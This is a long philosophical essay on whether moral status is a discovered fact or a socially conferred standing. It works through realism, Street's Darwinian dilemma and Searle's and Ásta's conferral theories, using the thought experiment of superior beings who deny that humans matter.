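# Whether moral status is discovered or ascribed, and whether superior beings could settle ours

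## Moral status, and what it would mean to discover or ascribe it

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others have reasons about how to treat it that do not depend on anyone else's interests. Nearly everyone agrees that adult humans have moral status, but philosophers disagree about what sort of fact this is. Some think it holds regardless of what anyone believes, some think communities create it, and some think that reasoning about how to act commits a person to accepting it. The disagreement becomes harder to ignore when the judges are not human. Suppose that beings far cleverer than humans arrive, study humanity at length, and sincerely announce that humans do not matter morally. Wherever humans can check their other claims, those claims turn out to be right.

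What would make the announcement true may differ from what would make it binding, so that humans would have to accept it, or would have no ground for complaint if the beings acted on it. *Conferralism* (Vaidya and Wallner 2024), a survey of the philosopher Ásta's work on properties that people bestow on things, uses the example of a baseball umpire. The umpire's call is final, so a pitch called a strike is a strike even when everyone else agrees that the ball missed the strike zone. The call binds the players even though it is wrong about the ball's path. A spectator with a better view may be right about the path but has no power to make the call. Whether the newcomers resemble the umpire or the spectator depends on what moral status is.

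### The status and its grounds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of an animal, which has moral status if people have any moral reason to spare it pain for its own sake, regardless of the effects on others. A fingernail has no moral status, and nobody needs to justify cutting one. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, take moral status to mean that a being's welfare counts toward that total. Their opponents think moral status gives others reasons that can prevail even when ignoring them would increase total welfare, and that someone who ignores those reasons wrongs that being.

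Philosophers who allow degrees of moral status call the highest one full moral status and usually attribute it to all ordinary adult humans. Its central feature is a stringent presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or interfering with it in similar ways, even to save several others. A threat to a very large number of lives might override the presumption, but there would still be reason to regret the act. Some writers add strong reasons to help the being and to treat it fairly. A lesser status could consist of weaker reasons or fewer of them. For example, there might be a presumption against causing a chicken pain but none against killing it.

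These reasons are impartial. A parent has one reason not to kill her child because she is its parent, and another because the child has moral status. A stranger or an intelligent Martian would have the second reason equally. So if humans have moral status in this sense, the clever newcomers have reason to respect it whether or not they feel any bond with humans.

A being's moral status differs from its grounds, which are the features that give it that status. Kant thought the ground was autonomy, the capacity to set ends by practical reasoning, while Peter Singer thinks it is sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Others have proposed membership of a species, or a relationship such as being somebody's child. Two people can therefore agree that a baby has full moral status but disagree about why. People commonly think that infants and people with severe cognitive impairments have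 full status and that most animals do not, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that no existing account of the grounds fully justifies this pattern.

Suppose moral status is grounded in a capacity that beings can have to different degrees. On a scalar view, more of the capacity brings more status. That threatens human equality, since people differ in most capacities and the cleverer ones would apparently have a stronger right not to be killed. On a threshold view, every being with enough of the capacity has the same status, however much more some of them have. This protects equality, but its defenders must explain why reasoning better makes no difference if reasoning matters so much. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar takes up a compromise from the philosopher Thomas Douglas, in which moderate improvements above a "weak" threshold don't raise status but very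 large ones might. Similarly, a language school might teach students of varying ability in one intermediate class and move up only those who are much better. The newcomers might outrank humans on a scalar view or above a weak threshold, but that would not support their announcement that humans have no moral status.

Legal personhood is distinct from moral status. Legislatures and courts decide who can own property, sue or claim the protection of a statute, and they can extend these powers to a company that nobody thinks matters for its own sake. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), the opening chapter of a volume edited by Clarke, Zohny and Savulescu, notes that some jurisdictions count human foetuses as legal persons, although secular philosophers do not usually regard them as persons. Slave-owning societies gave the enslaved fewer legal rights than the free, and their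 apologists defended those laws by claiming that the enslaved had a lesser moral status. That defence makes sense only if the moral claim is distinct from the law it is meant to support. The chapter rejects the moral claim, holding that all ordinary adult humans have equal moral status and that those societies ought to have treated them accordingly.

### Feature, status and treatment

People arguing about moral status often confuse three questions. Does a being have a certain feature, such as sentience? Does that feature give it moral status? Do others treat it as having moral status?

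Suppose that whether a crab feels pain is a matter of fact, and that biologists establish that it does. One person concludes that everyone has a reason not to hurt it. Another replies that the crab's pain matters morally only where a community has decided that it does. A strict Kantian answers that the crab has no moral status because it lacks autonomy. All three accept the biology and agree that the crab's pain is a matter of fact, but they still disagree about its moral status.

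In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle makes a parallel argument about biological functions. He accepts that the heart pumps blood as a fact of nature, but argues that people can call this its *function* only because they already value life and survival. If they valued thumping noises above everything else, the heart's function would be to thump, and the loudest heart would be the best one. Many biologists and philosophers of biology reject this account, as Searle acknowledges. But someone could argue the same way about moral status, accepting every fact about who suffers while holding that the importance of suffering comes from what people value. A realist about moral status therefore needs an argument that goes beyond realism about sentience.

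A being's moral status is also distinct from how others treat it. Kant thought that people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might lead them to mistreat humans. If that were the only reason, people would treat animals better for the sake of humans, and the animals would not need to have any moral status. People also deny some beings the treatment that their moral status calls for.

The announcement is ambiguous in this way. The newcomers might mean that humans lack some feature, such as consciousness, in which case humans are unusually well placed to correct them. They might accept that humans are conscious and rational but deny that this gives anyone a reason to spare them. Or they might only be saying how they intend to behave, without yet making any claim about what humans are owed.

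### Three senses of "objective"

"Objective" can mean different things when applied to moral status. In the sense that matters most here, a fact is objective if it is stance-independent, meaning that it holds whatever any judge believes, wants or decides. Cuneo's *Moral Stance-Independence* says, roughly, that a fact is stance-independent if one can fully explain what it consists in without mentioning anyone's attitudes, actual or counterfactual. The definition includes counterfactual attitudes, so it also excludes theories that define moral truth by the verdicts of an ideal observer, an imagined judge with full information and no bias. On those theories moral status still depends on a stance, though no real person has ever held it.

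A claim may also be objective in the sense that it is valid for every reasoner, of any culture or species. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, calls this standpoint-invariance, contrasts it with independence from attitudes, and uses it to develop an account on which morality owes its objective features to our attitudes. If every possible valuing agent had to recognise the status of persons because of what valuing involves, that status would be universal but would still depend on attitudes.

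In the weakest sense, a judgement is objective if the person who makes it can be wrong. Someone who denies that a five-dollar bill is money is wrong, even though it is money only because people accept it as money. Searle calls such facts epistemically objective, because they can be ascertained and are not matters of taste, and ontologically subjective, because they exist only relative to people's attitudes. So showing that we can be wrong about moral status does not by itself show that it is stance-independent.

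"Mind-independent" is a poor substitute for any of these terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* observes that creatures with minds design and build cars, yet a car's continued existence does not depend on anyone's mental activity. Pain raises a different difficulty, because it cannot exist without a mind to feel it, but whether a creature is in pain does not depend on an onlooker's opinion.

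### The test from the *Euthyphro*

Moral status is discovered if judges ascribe it to a being because the being has it, and ascribed if the being has it because they ascribe it. This distinction adapts a question about piety from Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates questions a man who is prosecuting his own father for murder and claims to know exactly what is pious. Euthyphro defines the pious as what is dear to the gods. Socrates points out that the gods quarrel, presumably about what is just and unjust, since arithmetic settles disputes about number and scales settle disputes about weight. One god may then love an act that another hates, which would make it both pious and impious. Euthyphro revises his definition to what *all* the gods love.

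Socrates then asks whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Euthyphro says they love it because it is pious. But what is dear to the gods is dear to them because they love it. Piety therefore explains the gods' love, and their love explains why pious acts are dear to them, so Socrates concludes that being pious and being dear to the gods cannot be the same thing. The gods' love is at most something that happens to pious acts. The argument depends on Euthyphro's answer. Someone who said that acts are pious because the gods love them would escape it, but would have to accept that the gods do not love acts for their piety.

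The test is useful because both sides can accept the same generalisation. Miller's *Euthyphro Dilemma* gives the general form used in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about: something has a moral property if and only if it tends to draw a certain response from certain respondents in certain circumstances. For moral status, the generalisation might be that a being has moral status if and only if fully informed and impartial judges would treat it as having moral status. "Detectivists" accept this because they think such judges are good at noticing who has moral status, while "projectivists" accept it because they think the judges' response is what having moral status consists in. Both expect the same verdicts, so surveying them could not show which view is right.

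Pain counts as something discovered. In The New York Review of Books in 2010, Colin McGinn, reviewing a later book of Searle's, remarked that being in pain does not depend on others assigning that status. Onlookers who deny that someone is in pain are mistaken, however many they are. The status of money, by contrast, is ascribed. Vaidya and Wallner observe that notes and coins are valuable because they are money, and that they are money because someone has decreed it. The material still has to suit the role, however, and McGinn doubts that anyone could turn electrons or regions of space into money by stipulation.

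Moral status is the disputed case. People talk about it as they would about pain when they say that slavery wronged its victims all along, even in places where nearly every free person approved of it, but more as they would about money when they speak of granting rights or admitting someone to the moral community. Usage doesn't settle whether moral status is discovered or conferred. On Ásta's scheme for conferred properties, someone who thinks it is conferred must explain who confers it, by what attitude or act, under what conditions, and what they are trying to track, if anything. An umpire, for example, tries to track the path of the ball. Would a community that conferred moral status be trying to track sentience or, as with money, nothing?

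Miller also describes an objection to the idea that God's commands create moral obligations, and it applies to the newcomers too. If they have no reason for denying that humans matter, their verdict is arbitrary. If they have reasons, those reasons seem to determine whether humans matter, and the newcomers are only reporting the conclusion. Defenders of divine command theory reply that when many reasons conflict, a command can settle the conflict, and the obligation can then consist in the command even though reasons led to it. This reply would help the newcomers only if they were entitled to settle such conflicts for everyone else.

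### What "superior" can mean

Intelligence, knowledge, moral insight, goodness, power and moral status are different things, and a being can have a great deal of one and little of another. If we call the newcomers superior, we need to specify in which respect.

A brilliant reasoner who had never met a creature that feels pain would lack knowledge that any nurse has. Intelligence also doesn't guarantee moral insight, the ability to tell what matters morally and how much. Aristotle defended slavery by arguing that some humans lack the capacity for significant deliberation and foresight and need masters who have it. He was wrong about the people his society enslaved, and wrong that poor foresight would make anyone fit to be owned. Moral insight doesn't guarantee goodness either, since a person can see that an act is cruel and do it anyway. Meanwhile, many people of modest intelligence are reliably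 kind. Power doesn't guarantee insight, since Plato's gods are very powerful but contradict one another about justice, so some of them must be wrong if there is a truth about it.

Goodness and moral status are easy to confuse because "morally superior" can mean either. Agar separates them by imagining two kinds of enhancement. One improves a person's moral dispositions, for instance by increasing empathy, so that the person acts better. The other raises the person's moral status, so that others owe the person more. On the usual view, a generous person has no stronger right not to be killed than a mean one, and infants have full moral status despite having no power and few if any virtues. Some theories connect goodness and status. On a Kantian view, the capacity to make moral judgements entitles persons to respect, but bad people have that capacity too.

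Agar calls a being with higher moral status than persons a post-person. Jeff McMahan, whose work Agar draws on, suggests what the difference might amount to. Even if killing one innocent person were justified to save a certain number of other innocent people, killing a post-person to save the same number might still be wrong. Whether post-persons are possible is disputed, and great intelligence alone would not prove that a being was one. This report therefore uses "superior being" to mean only a being that greatly exceeds humans in cognitive ability. Any further superiority needs its own argument, including the moral insight Agar relies on in urging humans to defer to such beings about moral status.

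### Realism, ascription and constructivism

Realists, defenders of ascription and constructivists answer the Euthyphro question about moral status differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), moral realists share the belief that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. Some accounts add that these facts are independent of human thought and practice. Here "realism" includes this stance-independence, because it is what the dispute is about. For a realist, judges at their best discover who has moral status, and the newcomers' announcement is true or false whoever makes it. On the ascription view, to have moral status is to be treated or described as having it, usually through conferral, the social process by which a group gives something a standing it would otherwise lack. A defender of this view would ask whose practice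 is in question, since humans might have moral status among humans and none among the newcomers. Constructivists hold that moral truths are what follows from the standpoint of a valuing or reasoning agent. They therefore deny that moral status exists apart from every such standpoint, but they also deny that custom can create or abolish it. For them the announcement is false if the newcomers' own reasoning commits them to recognise humans' moral status, even if none of them has noticed.

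## Moral status as a fact independent of what anyone thinks

Realists agree that the truth of the newcomers' announcement does not depend on who makes it. They disagree about what kind of fact would make it true, especially about whether that fact is part of the natural world that the sciences study.

### Naturalism and non-naturalism

Naturalists think that moral facts are natural facts. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006), which argues against realism, compares their view to the claim that water is H2O. People talked about water long before anyone knew its chemistry, and moral status might likewise turn out to be a natural property such as the capacity to suffer. Some naturalists doubt that anyone will ever be able to specify the property, but they all think moral facts can cause and explain events, as other natural facts do.

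Non-naturalists think that moral facts are irreducibly normative. On their view, these are facts about what there is reason to do, which can't be captured in biological or psychological terms and don't cause anything. That a crab suffers in boiling water is a natural fact, and that its suffering gives everyone a reason not to boil it is a further fact. Many non-naturalists deny that they are adding mysterious properties to the world. A naturalist and a non-naturalist can agree that sentience is the ground of moral status. But the naturalist might say that having moral status consists in being sentient, while the non-naturalist says it consists in the fact that sentience gives others reasons.

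Some naturalists are not realists in the sense used here. The philosopher Peter Railton identifies a person's good with what that person would want to want if fully informed. If a fully informed Ann would want to want a long life, a long life is part of her good, but it would stop being so if her desires changed enough. Street counts this view as antirealist because Ann's attitudes determine which natural facts make up her good. A realist about moral status must say that the same natural property would constitute it even if both humans and the newcomers cared about something else. The realist also cannot define "moral status" as whatever property humans actually care about, because the newcomers could define the phrase by their own concerns, and the two sides would then mean different things by it rather than disagree.

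Most academic philosophers are realists. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, the latest in the series, questioned 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show that, of the 1,719 who answered the question about moral realism, 62% accepted or leaned towards it, 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism, and 13% gave some other answer. A more detailed question drew 1,024 answers, and respondents could choose more than one view:

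| View | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 32% |
| Non-naturalism | 27% |
| Constructivism | 21% |
| Expressivism (moral claims express attitudes) | 11% |
| Error theory (moral claims aim at facts that do not exist) | 5% |

These figures record what philosophers believe and are not evidence that realism is true. And the questions were about morality in general, so someone could accept realism about the wrongness of lying and still doubt realism about moral status.

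### The robot gardener

Torrance (2013), in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, defends realism about moral status with the example of a household's robot gardener. It has a human shape and a silicon brain, and it can hold a conversation. Whenever its work falls short, its owner treats it in ways that make it show convincing signs of distress. Torrance asks whether the robot is really feeling distress, and whether it is really acceptable for the owner to treat it like that.

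Torrance thinks that both questions have correct answers that don't depend on a society's attitudes, and that a whole society could get both wrong. People might come to believe that their robots are conscious when the robots are no more sentient than a ride-on mower. They would then spend resources that humans could have used on needs the robots don't have. Or they might mistake robots with feelings for merely clever machines, and vast numbers of robots would suffer without anyone thinking that it mattered. Torrance observes that humans already make this second mistake about one another, when oppressors excuse their brutality by denying that their victims can suffer. His opponents, whom he calls social-relationists, have trouble describing any of this as a mistake, because they think that neither question has a correct answer beyond the attitudes a society comes to adopt.

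The answers may be very hard to find. Torrance compares the problem to the search for life on distant planets. Scientists may disagree about what would count as proof, but their disagreement doesn't make the existence of alien life a matter of opinion. He suggests eleven conditions for assessing whether an artificial being is conscious, including a neural structure like those that scientists associate with consciousness, needs and aversions, and the ability to report on its own experience.

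The two questions are connected because experiences are often pleasant or unpleasant. Torrance, for example, finds the hum of a fan mildly irritating and the voices outside his window mildly pleasant. Such feelings contribute to a creature's satisfaction or suffering, and ethics is centrally concerned with how actions affect others' satisfaction and suffering. Torrance concludes that a being's capacity for these states determines an important part of its moral status. He draws on Peter Singer's example of someone kicking a stone or a mouse. Being kicked would hurt the mouse, so it has an interest in being left alone, while the stone has no interests at all.

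This argument needs a further premise. Singer's contrast suggests that a being without feelings has no welfare to damage, which would make sentience necessary for moral status but wouldn't show that it is sufficient. To conclude that causing the robot's distress is wrong, Torrance needs the claim that a being's suffering gives others a reason not to cause it. For a realist, that claim must also be true whatever anyone values. Examining the robot couldn't establish it, and Torrance acknowledges that some people are realists about experience but not about morality.

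The same gap appears in a scene Torrance invents to make realism attractive. At a convention of future robots, some delegates argue that there is no fact of the matter about whether humans are conscious or can suffer. A human listening in would protest that there obviously is, since hardly anything is more certain to us than our own joys and miseries. That is a good reply about consciousness, but the delegates could accept it and still ask why human misery should matter to robots. The human could not answer that question by pointing to the misery again.

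### Arguments for realism

One argument for realism is that whole communities can be wrong about who matters, as slave-owning societies were. This is easy to explain if moral status is a fact independent of their attitudes. But antirealists can also explain error. Street describes a constructivist view on which a person's judgement is mistaken if it would not survive in reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting all of their judgements until they fit together. The argument therefore supports realism only if some errors would survive any amount of reflection. Suppose the newcomers reflect at length, remove every inconsistency from their values, and still see nothing wrong with farming humans for food. Many people would say they were still mistaken. That judgement assumes realism, and a constructivist might not share it.

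Another argument starts from the impartiality of moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if status came from a relationship such as belonging to the same species, a human would have a reason not to kill a human infant but a Martian would have none. Realists can say the reason comes from the infant and not from anyone's tie to it, so it applies to Martians too. This argument counts against theories on which each community confers status for itself, but it is less effective against constructivists who think every agent's own reasoning leads to the same conclusion.

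Realists also appeal to pain, because agony seems bad for the person who feels it whatever anyone thinks. Street replies that this depends on what pain is. If pain is a sensation that a creature need not mind, a drug might make a patient enjoy the sensation of a broken leg, and it's implausible that the sensation itself would still give the patient a reason to stop it. If a sensation is pain only when the creature dislikes it, its badness depends on the creature's attitude.

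A realist can accept that the sufferer's dislike is part of what makes pain bad. Street allows that, for realists, Hitler's depravity depends on what Hitler valued, but not on anyone's stance towards it. In the same way, a victim's dislike of pain could help to make torture wrong even if the torturer's opinion made no difference. The harder problem for realists is that Street discusses only the sufferer's own reason to stop the pain, while moral status concerns everyone else's reasons. The appeal to pain therefore leaves Torrance's missing premise unsupported.

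### Persistent disagreement

One of J. L. Mackie's two influential arguments against objective values, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), starts from disagreement. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of course notes, gives a crude version, in which the world's cultures agree about physics and mathematics but continue to disagree about ethics. Mackie did not think that this alone refutes realism. He calls the variation in moral codes "merely a truth of descriptive morality" (quoted in Philosophy Level's *Mackie's Argument from Relativity*), from which no conclusion about ethics follows. But he thought that differences in how people live explain the variation better than differences in how well they perceive moral truths. He found it more plausible that people in monogamous societies approve of monogamy because they live that way than that they have perceived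 a moral truth that polygamous societies missed.

Many disputes about moral status fit Mackie's argument from disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have routinely denied moral status to foreigners, racial minorities, women and the disabled, and that there is still no consensus about human foetuses, permanently unconscious humans or great apes.

Realists can reply that much of this disagreement comes from factual disputes or self-interest. People who disagree about whether fish matter may disagree about whether fish feel pain, and slave owners had an obvious interest in believing that the enslaved mattered less. If that is right, disagreement should shrink as people learn more and have less to gain from error. To some extent it has, since few people now deny on principle that all ordinary adult humans have full moral status. But some people who accept the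 same facts about what animals feel still disagree about their status, and there the realist has to say that the question is hard. Wiggins (2005), in *Objectivity in ethics; two difficulties, two responses*, takes Mackie's arguments as a challenge to look more closely at the resources of ethical thinking. These may include ways of settling such disputes that a list of differing customs leaves out.

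This reply is harder to defend in the case of the newcomers. They know the relevant facts at least as well as humans do, so ignorance of those facts would not explain why they think humans don't matter. Self-interest might explain it if they had plans for humans or for the land humans live on. If they had nothing to gain, the realist would have to conclude that one side had made a purely moral error, but could not yet say which.

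### Facts that demand action

Mackie's other argument is that objective values would be too strange to believe in. According to Philosophy A Level, he wrote that they would be "entities or qualities or relations of a very strange sort". Pomona College gives two reasons they would be strange. Believing in them would be enough to motivate people to act, unlike believing an ordinary fact such as the height of a wall. People would also need a special faculty to know about them, since nobody can see or touch them. Mackie concluded that objective values do not exist. Philosophers usually call him an error theorist, although *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* disputes the label.

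Naturalists can reply more simply that if moral status consists in something like the capacity to suffer, it isn't a strange entity, and people can learn about it by ordinary observation and theory. They can also deny that recognising a moral fact must motivate anyone, since a fact can give someone a reason to act even if that person knows it and doesn't care. Philosophers surveyed by PhilPapers were almost evenly divided on whether sincere moral judgement always motivates, with 41% accepting or leaning towards the view that it does and 39% accepting or leaning towards the view that it need not.

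Non-naturalists accept that moral facts are unlike other facts, but argue that Mackie's standard would rule out too much. Fossils give us reason to believe that dinosaurs existed, whether or not we want to believe it. The fact that we have this reason is also normative, and nobody can see or touch it. Someone who rejects all such facts cannot consistently claim that we have reason to accept Mackie's argument.

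If recognising that humans matter would necessarily move the newcomers to spare them, the newcomers' complete indifference would show that they had not recognised it. If moral knowledge need not motivate, they might know that humans matter and still be unmoved, so their conduct would be no evidence about whether humans matter.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street's argument starts from the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value. People nearly everywhere think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay those who help them. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left few descendants. Street thinks that selection worked mainly on more basic tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's urge to protect its offspring, and that these later shaped our considered judgements.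 If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, our considered views about infanticide would probably have been different. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and presents the argument as conditional on their being roughly right.

The realist then has to say how these selective pressures are related to the moral truth. If they are unrelated, most of our moral judgements are probably false, including those about who has moral status. Street compares letting selection shape one's values to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck.

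If selection has distorted nearly all of people's value judgements, reflection will not correct them, because people who reflect on their values always assess some of these judgements in the light of others. They would be checking bad judgements against other bad ones, and making the judgements consistent would not bring people any nearer to the truth.

Suppose instead that there is a relation, and that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis, in competition with others. Its rival, the adaptive link account, says that value judgements spread because they made our ancestors behave in ways that helped them to reproduce, whether or not the judgements were true. Parents who thought they should care for their children cared for them, and so left more descendants. Street thinks that the rival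 is better for three reasons:

- It is simpler, because it doesn't need independent moral truths.
- It is clearer. A creature that fails to notice a predator may be eaten, but it is obscure how failing to notice an irreducibly normative truth would harm it.
- It explains more, including tendencies that many of us now reject, such as the tendency to think that outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of one's own group.

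Two of Street's examples are especially relevant to moral status: the tendency to discount outsiders and the belief that killing humans is much more serious than killing other animals. The adaptive link account explains both but does not establish whether either is correct.

Selection could well have taught our ancestors to notice natural facts such as suffering, but Street argues that this doesn't solve the problem for naturalists. To know that moral status consists in the capacity to suffer, and not in some other natural property, people have to rely on their existing moral judgements, which selection also shaped. Another suggestion is that moral insight is a by-product of some other ability, as our talent for astrophysics must be. Street finds this implausible if the other ability evolved for reasons unconnected with moral truth, because a specialised capacity for detecting such truths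 would be as unlikely to arise by accident as a fully developed eye. If the other ability already involved some grasp of moral truth, the realist still has to explain where that grasp came from.

Realists have answered in several ways. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the tracking account by arguing that the three main objections to it are flawed. A Harvard University course handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), sets out the common reply that Street's argument would also refute realism about reasons for belief, a conclusion many philosophers find absurd. But Street accepts that the argument probably extends that far, so this reply makes Street's view harder to accept without refuting it.

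The most promising answer is that our judgements could be right without selection having tracked the truth. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that one horn of the dilemma is harmless to realists if a certain normative claim is true, and that the other is harmless if the claim is false. Either way, the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already face about moral knowledge. For example, selection made us dislike injuries because they hinder reproduction, and this led us to believe that suffering is bad. If suffering really is bad, selection led us to a true belief, even though its truth played no part in the process. If suffering is not bad, the belief is false, and scepticism about it is the correct response.

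Street would object that this reply assumes the kind of moral judgement that is under suspicion. That is true, but people also have to rely on their senses to check whether their senses are reliable. The two cases differ, however, because real predators are part of our best explanation of why we see predators, and we may not need the wrongness of cruelty to best explain why we condemn it. The reply shows that realism is consistent with our evolutionary history, but gives no independent reason to think our moral judgements are true.

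### Whether intelligence gives access to the fact

Torrance distinguishes whether a question about moral status has a correct answer from whether anyone can find it. A realist is committed only to the claim that a correct answer exists. There could be a fact about whether humans matter that nobody, however intelligent, could discover.

On a naturalist view, the newcomers would need to know which natural properties humans have and which of those properties constitutes moral status. Their intelligence would help a great deal with the first task, since they might understand human brains far better than any neuroscientist does. For the second, the naturalists Street discusses recommend starting from the moral judgements that seem most secure and bringing them into the best possible fit with one another and with science. A cleverer being could do this faster and with fewer inconsistencies, but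 the result would depend on the judgements it started from. A being that began with no concern for anyone's suffering but its own could reach a perfectly coherent view in which human suffering counted for nothing.

On a non-naturalist view, moral facts have no effects, so the newcomers could not detect them with any instrument. They would have to reason more like mathematicians. Better reasoners can derive more from a set of axioms and are quicker to notice when the axioms conflict. But if two sets of moral axioms are both consistent, it's unclear how better reasoning would reveal which set is true.

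Intelligence may still help beings gain moral knowledge. Cleverer beings might notice that their reasons for caring about one another apply equally to humans. But they would have to accept those reasons already, which realism does not guarantee.

### Whether the dilemma reaches superior beings

The newcomers' moral judgements have causes too. Street argues that any causal influence on what someone values could create the same dilemma if it is so extensive that treating it as a distortion would lead to scepticism, and if there is a better scientific explanation for the resulting judgements than that they tracked the truth.

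If the newcomers evolved by natural selection, their judgements would probably meet both conditions. Selection would have favoured ancestors who cared about those who could help or harm them, and humans could do neither. That would explain why they think humans don't matter, whether or not they are right.

The newcomers might instead be artificial. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) argues that the apparent moral judgements of current AI systems reflect principles that their designers chose. Lu contrasts them with a possible future AI that could work out moral principles for itself and revise them. Such an AI would not be bound by its designers' direct instructions, but it would still have to start from some values, and something would have caused it to have them. The same is true of beings that redesign their own minds, because they use their old values to choose new ones.

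To escape the dilemma, superior beings would need to show how the moral truth is part of the best explanation of their moral judgements, or why the process that formed their values was likely to lead to true beliefs anyway. Being highly intelligent would not be enough to show either.

Humans can take little comfort from this, because natural selection also explains why humans think that humans matter. They also cannot simply borrow Skarsaune's style of reply. If humans may assume that suffering matters and conclude that evolution led them to the truth, the newcomers may assume that only minds like theirs matter and conclude that their own history led them to the truth. A realist can still believe that one side is right, but needs a reason to trust that side's starting assumption, and it must be a reason that the other side could not equally give for its own.

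## Moral status as a standing that communities confer

On the ascription view, humans have moral status because a community gives it to them, much as communities turn paper into money and residents into citizens. Someone who holds this view does not need a reason to trust one side's starting assumption over the other's, as the realist did, because neither side has overlooked a fact. Defenders still have to explain how a community could confer moral status, and they can draw on detailed theories of how institutions work.

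### How conferral works

In *Social Ontology*, Searle (2006) imagines a community that builds a wall around its dwellings. At first the wall physically keeps people out. It slowly decays until only a line of stones remains, which keeps people out only because they still accept it as a boundary they must not cross. Searle gives the general form as "X counts as Y in context C". Here X is the line of stones, Y is a boundary, and C is that community. People who accept the line's status as a boundary also accept the rights, duties and permissions that come with it, which Searle calls deontic powers. A villager who accepts the boundary therefore has a reason not to cross it, even if they want to.

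Citizenship has the same form. A person born in a certain country (X) may count as a citizen (Y) under that country's law (C). No doctor could discover her citizenship by examining her, but it allows her to vote and may oblige her to serve on a jury. Ásta's questions about conferred properties bring out how much more a defender of conferral has to explain in the case of moral status:

| Question | Citizenship | Moral status |
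|---|---|---|
| Who confers it? | An official with legal authority | Members of a community, with nobody in charge |
| What do they confer? | Rights such as voting, and duties such as jury service | Claims against killing, cruelty and neglect |
| In which setting? | A procedure under one country's law | Everyday dealings within the community |
| Which feature do they try to track? | Place of birth or length of residence | Perhaps sentience, reason or species |

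Officials can misjudge whether someone has the feature that a status is supposed to depend on. Suppose a clerk accepts a forged birth certificate and registers Tom, who was born abroad, as a citizen by birth. On Searle's formula, the rule determines who is a citizen, so Tom isn't one, and everyone who treats him as one is mistaken. On Ásta's account, the clerk's judgement confers the status, so Tom is a citizen until somebody revokes it.

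The same difference would affect moral status. A community might accept that any creature able to suffer matters morally, but wrongly believe that crabs can't suffer. On a view modelled on Searle's, crabs have moral status there and the community has misapplied its own rule. On a view modelled on Ásta's, they have none until people believe crabs can suffer. Neither view appeals to a fact beyond the community's practices that could show the rule itself to be wrong.

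Ásta also distinguishes institutional statuses, which authorities confer by explicit acts, from communal ones, which people confer through their attitudes and behaviour. Institutional statuses carry rights and duties, while communal statuses bring influence but no rights. In some groups, for instance, people let tall members talk for longer, though tall members have no right to the extra time. Moral status doesn't fit comfortably in either category, because no authority confers it, yet it includes some of the strictest claims anyone has.

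Searle has tried to fit human rights into his theory. Most rights belong to roles such as citizen, professor or husband, and Searle (2014), in *Derechos humanos*, asks how people can have rights solely because they are human. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 169*, he had suggested in *Making the Social World* (2010) that people at some point began to treat being human as a status that could carry rights.

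This makes it hard to say when such rights began. The universal right to free speech may have come into existence when Europeans recognised it during the Enlightenment, or it may always have existed. Searle thinks his theory can respect both intuitions, but *A Critique of the Status Function Account of Human Rights* disputes this. *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World* objects that people have human rights even where nobody recognises them.

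Searle can answer part of the objection. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, he points out that if a banknote falls through a crack in the mint's floor and nobody ever thinks about it, it is still money, because people accept notes of that kind as money. Similarly, a child born on an undiscovered island could have a right that people elsewhere accept for all humans. This doesn't help when a community refuses to accept the right for a whole class of people, which is why unjust communities are the main difficulty for the ascription view.

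### Personhood as a bundle of obligations

The fullest recent statement of the view is *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. The paper is mainly about AI, but its account is meant to cover humans too. It defines personhood as an "addressable bundle of obligations". An entity is addressable if others can reliably identify it, communicate with it and hold it to account, as they can with a human who has a body and a name or a company that has a registered office. The bundle contains the entity's responsibilities to society and its rights, which are society's obligations to it. Moral status corresponds most closely to these rights.

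Societies can confer some of the rights and duties in the bundle without conferring the rest. Leibo and colleagues take this idea from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on property, which showed that ownership consists of separate rights. A tenant farmer, for example, can grow crops on a field without being entitled to sell it. Similarly, a society could hold an AI liable for damages and let it sign contracts without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

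A society confers these obligations through norms, which Leibo and colleagues regard as patterns of sanctioning. People queue in a café partly because others glare at anyone who pushes in, and if everyone stopped minding, pushing in would no longer be inappropriate. Having a right to do something means being able to do it without sanction, and anyone who violates the right may face sanctions. Legal persons get their standing from explicit norms such as statutes and court rulings, while moral persons get theirs from implicit norms, which people learn by watching what others do and punish. No individual can change these norms alone, so they can be very stable.

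This explains how a community with nobody in charge could confer moral status. It is less clear that sanctions can give people the right kind of reason to respect that status. A stranger's moral status is supposed to give someone a reason not to kill them even when the killer would go undetected and so has no sanction to fear. Leibo and colleagues say that people call a norm moral to claim that it is exceptionally important and applies very widely. That account describes how seriously people take the norm, but someone who expects to escape punishment may still ask why it should bind them.

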